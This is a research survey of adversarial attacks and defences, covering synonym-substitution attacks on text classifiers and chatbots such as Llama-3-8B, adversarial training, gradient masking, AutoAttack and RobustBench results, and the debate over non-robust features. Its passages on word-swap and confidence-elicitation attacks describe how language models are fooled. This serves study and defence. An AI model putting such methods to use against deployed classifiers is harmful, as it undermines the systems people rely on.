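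Results for synonym attacks are also mixed. According to *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), attacks succeeded less often against larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, but more often against larger versions of GPT-2. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, another set of film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6%, and the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer model, fell from 95.2% to 8.6%. BGE-M3, which has five times as many weights as BERT, also fell to 6.6%. These tests used TextFooler's default filters, so they include sentences whose meaning the attack changed.

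*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that three older types of text-message spam classifier fell below 20% accuracy under every attack, while BERT held up fairly well against visible edits.

Developers can also skip training a classifier and prompt a chatbot for a label. Many such systems return only text, without the confidence scores TextFooler needs. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) gets around this by prompting the model to state its confidence. For each review, the model makes 20 guesses at the label and rates its confidence in each, from "highest" to "lowest". The attack converts these ratings to points and adds them up to score each class. It then replaces up to five words with synonyms, keeping each change that lowers the current label's score.

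The researchers traced the attack on one review. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, classified a review calling a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women" as positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that score to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78, which changed the label. The attack then replaced "fanciful" with "awesome", which raised the score to 0.94. Stronger praise can suggest a negative review here because the review begins with "although", so praise in the first half suggests criticism in the second. The objection about meaning applies here too, since "refreshingly" expressed much of the praise and "a blithely serious heed" is unnatural English.

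Overall, the attack succeeded on 19.7% of the SST-2 sentences that Llama-3-8B had classified correctly and 30.7% of the news items. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 17.9% and 38.3%. These rates are far below TextFooler's against BERT, but they don't show that the chatbots are more robust, because this attack could change at most five words and could use only the models' own reports of confidence. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the news items was also low before the attack, at 61.6%, compared with 94.2% for BERT, which was trained for the task.

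Simple edits seem to work less well on some newer systems. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonyms, distracting sentences and search-based attacks barely affected Jev, a recent model built to make decisions with calibrated confidence. But attacks have also improved. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), language models wrote adversarial texts that also fooled models not used in the attack.

### What adversarial training adds

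Early attempts to train text classifiers on adversarial examples achieved little. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's altered film-review sentences to BERT's training data and retrained it, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same with 7,382 sentences from TextFooler and, separately, with 825 from their stricter version. They found no significant gain in robustness from either set. The 2018 synonym attack had also defeated a model trained on that attack's examples. Jin's and Morris's groups both made their examples once, for the original model, and didn't replace them as the weights changed.

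Another approach computes new perturbations at every training step, using PGD on the word vectors. Wang and Lin found that this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 only from 6.6% to 8.7%. They say the likely reason is that most of the perturbed vectors don't correspond to real words, so the model trains on inputs that no attacker could write. The method also made training RoBERTa 6.3 times slower.

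A method that needs much less computation did better in their tests. During training, it divides the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and adjusts that number to how uncertain the model is about each example. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 43.3% and DeBERTa's to 56.1%, and RoBERTa took only about 10% longer to train. Wang and Lin attribute the improvement to better-calibrated confidence. But TextFooler uses the model's confidence to choose its words, so changing how confidence responds to edits may make adversarial texts harder to find without eliminating them, as gradient masking does for images. An attack that uses only the predicted labels would be a useful check.

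Howe and colleagues had more success by repeating the attack throughout training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 texts from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation.

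The protection was narrower than these figures suggest, because it depended on where the attack placed its tokens. It carried over to a weaker attack that also adds tokens at the end. When the researchers inserted the tokens 90% of the way through a spam-task email, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, but the smaller ones kept much less. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The models had apparently learned, in part, to ignore odd text near the end.

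For every Pythia model tested on spam, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

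## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples: how robust they have become

Adversarial training has worked better for images than for text because a small step in pixel space always leads to another image. A network can therefore train on exactly the inputs an attacker would use. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step FGSM examples in 2014. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) replaced the single step with many small ones and wrote the goal of training as one formula. Most robust image classifiers still follow this approach.

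### Training against the worst case

Instead of the average loss on the training images, Mądry and Makelov's group minimised the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker looks for the change to the image that maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and the developer chooses the network's weights to minimize that maximum. Only the highest loss near each photograph counts, so a network that classifies almost every nearby image correctly is still scored on the one it gets wrong.

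Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Salvatore and colleagues give the update as

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + η sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_k, y)) )

where η is the step size and Π moves the image back inside the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
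2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Raise or lower every pixel value by η, whichever increases the loss.
4. If a value has left its permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, PGD might start with a pixel at brightness 120 and change it by 3 levels per round, staying within 8 levels of the original. If the gradient is positive for three rounds, the value rises to 123, then 126, then 129, which PGD clips to the limit of 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case the next round lowers it to 125. FGSM would have jumped to 128 and stopped. In an exactly linear network the gradient never changes, so the extra rounds would gain nothing. Salvatore and colleagues therefore take PGD's advantage over FGSM as evidence that linearity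 can't fully explain adversarial examples.

During training, the program runs this attack on each batch of images against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Making new examples for each batch avoids a weakness of the early text experiments, in which researchers made their adversarial examples once and reused them. It still doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst image within the budget.

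On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RobustBench lists the 2017 model at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. It lists an ordinary network at 94.78% and 0.0%.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other defences seemed to offer more protection with fewer drawbacks, but many worked only by gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from that year's ICLR conference.

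A defence that rounds pixel values before classifying the image is a simple example. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the network forwards but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

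Gradient masking is hard to rule out, as a recent case shows. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed adding an operation to a trained robust network that replaces activations close to their average with the average itself, which removes small disturbances. In the paper's own test on a small network, a version of PGD adapted to the defence reduced robustness somewhat, but most of the improvement survived. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, the operation seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, an attack with BPDA then cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the operation. The 75.28% figure was probably too high because the operation is flat around the average, which hides part of the gradient.

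Attackers can also use another model's gradients. A 2021 defence added a block to an existing robust network and reached 71.28% robust accuracy under the standard tests. Adversarial examples made for the original network lowered this to 64.20%. The original network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the added block had apparently made the network less robust. Three other published defences in the ranking have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

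### A common test

Part of the problem was that researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of that freedom by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on ratios of differences between logits. The second loss helps because a network can mask its gradient by producing huge logits. If the top class leads by 1,000, a computer rounds the probabilities of all other classes to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The ratios avoid this problem because they stay the same when every logit is multiplied by the same number. The third attack looks for the shortest path across the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and keeps the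 changes that help, so it needs no gradient and masking can't stop it.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on one well-trained model, ordinary PGD left 58% of 50 test images correctly classified. The first of AutoAttack's PGD versions reduced this to 54% and the second to 52%.

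RobustBench relies on AutoAttack to measure robustness. Croce and colleagues generally accept only networks that have mostly nonzero gradients, use no randomness when classifying, and don't run an optimiser on each input, because defences that break these rules often obstruct the attack without making the network more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and one such submission lowered the figure for MeanSparse. AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples, and Talluri cites a newer attack that did better on 16 of 20 defended models.

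### The best results by late 2026

The table shows how the CIFAR-10 results in RobustBench have developed at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With additional unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and more data, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| With 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
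| With 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model trained by Bartoldson and colleagues remained first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the rankings in June 2026. An attacker can still fool it on about one in five of the photographs it otherwise classifies correctly, with changes of no more than 3% of the brightness range.

Much of the progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the 2024 model used 6,000 synthetic images for every real one. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that helps explain why this works. In a simple statistical model of images, robust classification takes more training examples than ordinary classification, and the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

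On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the top model in the ranking by Croce and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. The ranking leaves out a result that is probably better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large network trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. If the previous record was the 59.56% that the ranking gives for a 2023 model, the new one is about 71%.

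### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for the 186 robust models in RobustBench. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design and with the best ordinary model of any design.

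| Images and budget | Loss against a similar design | Loss against the best model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget of 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and robust training costs far more there.

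The comparison with similar designs is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models owe much of their accuracy to enormous collections of additional images. Bunzel tried to exclude such models in a separate comparison, but the filter evidently failed, because the highest ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%, the score of CoCa, which was trained on billions of additional images. The comparison with similar designs is also imperfect. For about half of the models, though none of those tested on ImageNet, Bunzel had to substitute a related design whose ordinary accuracy was known.

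These averages also include many older models. The leading CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the same ranking, although that network is much smaller, and one of equal size might do better. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

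The PGD loop gives a good idea of how much computation adversarial training takes, which *VanillaBench* doesn't measure. An ordinary training step needs one pass forwards through the network and one backwards. Each round of PGD adds another pair, so training with three rounds takes about four times as much computation, and training with ten takes about eleven times as much. Testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran its attacks on only a quarter of the test images to reduce it. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) trained each version of its networks only once for the same reason, so it couldn't separate small differences from chance.

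Developers can save most of the extra computation by going back to a single gradient step from a random starting point. A small network trained this way in 2020 reached a robust accuracy of 43.21%, almost as high as the 2017 model's, but its clean accuracy was about four points lower.

The protection also depends on how the image is changed. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. In a benchmark that Talluri describes, researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

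### Gradients that a person can read

Adversarial training also changes what researchers see inside a network. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues drew the first-layer weights of their MNIST networks as images and found that the weights of the adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret than those of the ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues later found a similar change in the input gradients of image classifiers. The gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise scattered over the picture, while that of a robust network tends to follow the object's edges.

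The linear view suggests a reason. Because adversarial training penalises a steep loss, slight sensitivity to thousands of unrelated pixels becomes expensive, and the network does better to depend on pixels that carry strong evidence. (A later section discusses the idea that robust networks drop some features altogether.)

This makes gradient-based heat maps of robust networks easier to read. It also seemed to suggest that such networks classify images more as people do, and some evidence supports this. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite a 2020 experiment in which Golan and colleagues made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network. But when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little.

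### Robust networks that disagree with people

Reznik and colleagues found a way to pit robust networks against each other with images that people can classify. They used four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, and made the images with BigGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture. For each image they assigned one class to one network and a different class to another. They might want the first network to see a lion and the second a race car. A search program then adjusted 130 numbers, 128 controlling the picture's details and two controlling the mix of the two classes, to minimise

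−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. The sum is small only if both networks are confident in their assigned classes. The program tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. It needed no gradients, so masking couldn't affect the result. With eight classes and six pairs of networks, the researchers selected 1,008 images.

Sixty people then judged 168 images each, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image, and the majority choice of nine predicted the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks predicted a person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The networks did no better when people said they were certain, or when all ten people agreed.

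The 50% figure is weak evidence against the networks, because the experiment's design fixes their average agreement with people at 50%. On every image, the two networks give different answers and the person must pick one of them, so exactly one network agrees with the person. The experiment could still show whether any of the four networks did much better than the others. When the researchers simulated people who see as one of the networks does, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real people, no network came close to that, so none of the four has boundaries much more like people's than the others do.

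Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They share something with human vision, but they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images still favour disagreement because the researchers chose them to make two robust networks disagree, so the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

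The researchers found no sign that more robust networks agree better with people, though with only 17 networks they could have missed a moderate link. Their results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training controls what a network does within a small distance of its training photographs, and these images lie well outside that range. The training objective doesn't specify where the boundary between a lion and a race car should be that far out.

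### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues approached the same region from another side, with the images described earlier, which they made from random noise by following the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident in a class. Their estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 3,060 dimensions against about 10 for photographs, is a participation ratio,

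d = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the images along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The network's figure was still rising after a million samples, so its true value is unknown.

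The researchers then repeated the measurement on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Starting from noise, they followed the gradient until CLIP's similarity score for the image and caption reached 0.6. For "a photo of a bedroom", the images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The result was nearly the same for the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and both sets of images look like noise.

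This suggests that the measurement mainly shows how easily an optimiser can raise CLIP's score from almost any starting point, rather than what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The threshold for "bedroom" is also unusual because it excludes nearly all actual photographs of bedrooms. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, and noise scores about 0.25.

Four of their 18 CIFAR-10 networks illustrate how the number of dimensions falls as robust accuracy rises.

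| Robust accuracy | Dimensions (participation ratio) | Images made from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable horse, dog and deer |

The last two rows list only the classes that produced recognisable images. Averaged over all ten classes, the most robust networks still have about 250 dimensions. ImageNet networks show the same trend.

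Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until the set of images they call "cat" is as narrow as the human one. But their method itself creates part of the link between dimension and robustness. It starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and follows the gradient until the network confidently labels the image "cat". When a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough and the images keep nearly all the variation of the noise, whereas when it is hard to fool, the gradient has to overwrite the noise. The distances are consistent with this explanation. The images hardly moved from their starting points for the networks whose images varied in the most dimensions. For the networks with the fewest, the average squared distance was about 600, more than the 512 that separates two random noise images. The number of dimensions and the robust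 accuracy therefore both partly measure how far an image must move before the label changes.

The 90% threshold may strengthen the trend further. Ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence in photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones typically have only 60% to 70%. The threshold is therefore much higher than the confidence robust networks usually have in a photograph of a real cat, which makes the search longer and probably reduces the number of dimensions. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence in photographs would show how much this matters.

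### Are photographs a fair stand-in for human concepts?

The comparison also needs a figure for people, which Salvatore and colleagues took from photographs. But people recognise far more than photographs as cats, including drawings, toys and very noisy pictures. The participants in Reznik and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed on images that often didn't look natural. The definition of an adversarial example also depends on the assumption that any image within 8/255 of a cat photograph is still a cat, and those images extend in all 3,072 directions. In that strict sense, the human concept of a cat has as many dimensions as the network's.

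The participation ratio gives little weight to such small variations, so adding them to the photographs would leave the human figure at about 10. A fairer test would start from noise, as the researchers did with the networks, and change it only until a person sees a cat. If people can still recognise a cat in an even blend of a photograph and random noise, the formula gives about 54 dimensions for the blends, using a standard deviation for CIFAR-10 pixel values of about a quarter of the brightness range. If people can still recognise a cat with 30% photograph and 70% noise, the figure is about 560.

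Either number is far below the 3,060 of an ordinary network, so the contrast with ordinary networks would hold. The most robust networks average 250, which lies between the two numbers, so the claim that even these networks accept a much wider range of images than people do is less certain. Whether it is true depends on how faint a cat people can recognise in noise, which the study didn't measure.

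## Ilyas et al. 2019: learning from images that look mislabelled

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples come from scattered pockets of error in the network, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed its nearly linear behaviour, and Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of the problem lies in the data. In their view, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, on new images as well as on the training set. An ordinary network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image. Their main evidence is an experiment in which a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from a training set that looks almost entirely mislabelled.

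### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. The researchers rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average of y · g(x) ≥ ρ

This means that the feature tends to be higher for one class than for the other, so it helps to predict the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

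average of [ min y · g(x + δ) over the permitted δ ] ≥ γ

A robust feature still points to the correct class on average when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature points to the correct class on average in unaltered images, but an attacker can use permitted changes to make it point to the wrong class on average.

For example, suppose y · g(x) averages 0.3. If the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 on any image, the average stays at 0.2 or above and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 1 on every image, the average falls to −0.7 and the feature is not robust.

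A linear feature can be both reliable and fragile. If g(x) is w · x plus a constant, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower y · g(x) by ε‖w‖₂. When the classes are equally common, this reverses the feature if ε is more than half the distance between the two class averages, measured along w. But the feature's usefulness depends on that distance relative to how much the images vary along w. If the averages are very close but the images vary even less, the feature predicts the label very well and a tiny change reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two bell-shaped clouds of data, where the harm an attacker can do depends on the mismatch between L2 distance and distance relative to the data's spread. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is similar, but they suspected it came from overfitting, whereas these features also work on new images.

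Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The central experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such useful patterns. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original training images.
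2. Choose a target class t for each training image x.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to minimise L(θ, x′, t), keeping the altered image x′ within an L2 distance of 0.5 from x.
4. Label the altered image t.
5. Train a new network on these relabelled images alone, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The changes are almost invisible, so to a person the new training set looks like CIFAR-10 with the wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose t at random, so one dog might be labelled "ship" and the next "truck". In the other, they set t to the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". They also repeated both versions with photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

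| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random relabelling, what a person sees in an image is unrelated to its label, so the new network has to learn from the perturbations. If these exploited only quirks of the first network, what the new network learned would not help it classify real photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, which implies that the perturbations towards "ship" contain something that real photographs of ships also contain.

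Fixed relabelling is a harder test because the visible content predicts the wrong label. A network that relied on the visible objects would label every dog in the test set a frog. The new network gave shifted labels like this on only 16.2% of the test images and the correct label on 43.7%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects.

The researchers also made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which changes of this size seldom fool. A network trained on the fixed version of this set had an accuracy of only 5.8%, and 65.5% of its answers were the shifted labels. The effect therefore depends on the patterns that an ordinary network is sensitive to, since wrong labels and PGD alone are not enough to produce it.

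### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues then tried the reverse, a training set from which an ordinary network would learn only robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, on the assumption that it uses mainly such features. Let r(x) be the activations in its second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the scores. For each training image x with label y, they took another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent to

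minimise ‖r(x_r) − r(x)‖₂ over x_r

They gave the result, x_r, the label y. The features the robust network uses have nearly the same values in x_r as in x. Everything else in x_r should come from the random starting image and so have no connection with y, although the procedure doesn't check this. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The control images still looked mostly like the random images they started from.

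The table compares networks trained on these sets with two networks trained on the original images. The budgets are L2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
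| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network never trained on an adversarial example, but it was far more robust than the first. The control rules out that the image-altering procedure makes networks robust regardless of which features it copies. The researchers concluded that vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method. Training on the robustified set still produced much less robustness than adversarial training, and later researchers disagree about why.

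### Transfer and faithful explanations

According to the theory, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses those features in one network will therefore often reverse them in another. If so, network designs that learn more from a ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easier to fool with its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern, but they compared only five designs.

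Some interpretability methods make the noisy heat maps of ordinary networks clearer, for example by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. But if the network uses patterns that mean nothing to people, a map that makes sense to people must leave out part of what the network uses. Such a map can reassure a developer while hiding the reason for the next mistake. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix this with better explanations alone and have to train the network differently.

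In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared the input gradients of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on a CT image of a kidney. The adversarially trained network's gradient was concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while the ordinary network's looked almost like noise. A doctor might prefer the adversarially trained network's gradient map, but it doesn't explain the ordinary network's decisions.

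### Did the labels give the answer away?

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two initially sceptical commenters reproduced the relabelling experiment with their own code, and nobody reported a failed attempt. The dispute was mainly about what the result means.

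Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation towards "ship" may also slightly strengthen a robust feature of ships, such as a large patch of blue. With random relabelling, nothing else visible predicts the label, so a network could learn from this slight change. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly relabelled set, but only 6.81% after training on the set with fixed relabelling. Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3%, and possibly more than Goh's simple classifier could detect. Fixed relabelling is better evidence for non-robust features, even though it gave a lower accuracy.

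Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the relabelling experiment is an indirect way of copying it.

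Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepting much of this but arguing that it supports their theory. If the first network labels a horse on a green background "frog", the second can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true in CIFAR-10. Copying a network's features produces a good classifier only if those features are useful on real images. Wallace's result still shows that successful learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of non-robust features, since a green background is easy to see. To infer non-robust features, the perturbations must also be small and the visible content must point to the wrong class.

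### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network without containing useful patterns. The attack changes an image of class y to

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) + average of L(θᵢ, x + δ, y) over ten other networks

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label t. The second keeps ten other networks on the correct label. These have the same design as the target but different random starting weights. A pattern that really suggests class t should affect all eleven networks, so the attack has to find a weakness specific to the target.

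With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled its target 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with both attacks.

| Attack used to make the training set | Correct answers on ordinary test images | Shifted answers |
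|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, same budget | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, same budget | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the real classes from the non-transferring examples. This undermines the claim that all adversarial examples consist of useful features. It supports the explanation of transfer, though, because removing transfer also removed the useful signal. It also counters part of Wallace's argument, since these images fool the first network just as reliably, yet training on them doesn't copy that network's ability to classify photographs.

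The PGD rows weaken another part of the original claim. With the L-infinity budget, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so it relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks trained on the fixed set predict the correct labels more accurately than the shifted ones, but this evidently depends on the attack.

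Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to learn a function that changes sharply between nearly identical images.

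His objection to the definitions is more basic. Any function counts as a feature, so one can take a robust feature and define a second that matches it on all real images but has the opposite sign just beside them. Every data set then has non-robust features, and researchers learn nothing about the data by saying so. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition doesn't fully capture what they mean. The experiments are more informative than the definition, because an artificial feature of this kind wouldn't teach a new network to classify real photographs.

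Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed attacks can exploit useful features, so a network would still be vulnerable if every bug were removed. They said they had never meant to rule out bugs or to suggest that the data was the only cause.

### How common are the bugs?

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. They call an adversarial example a bug if it works without adding or removing patterns that predict the label. To detect bugs, they trained four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed between the original image and the altered one, then divided that by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks'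 output hardly changed, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means that it changed as much as it typically does between real images of the two classes.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell quickly as the L-infinity budget grew:

| Budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

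Bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, PGD almost always alters patterns that other networks also use, even though Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every image at that budget.

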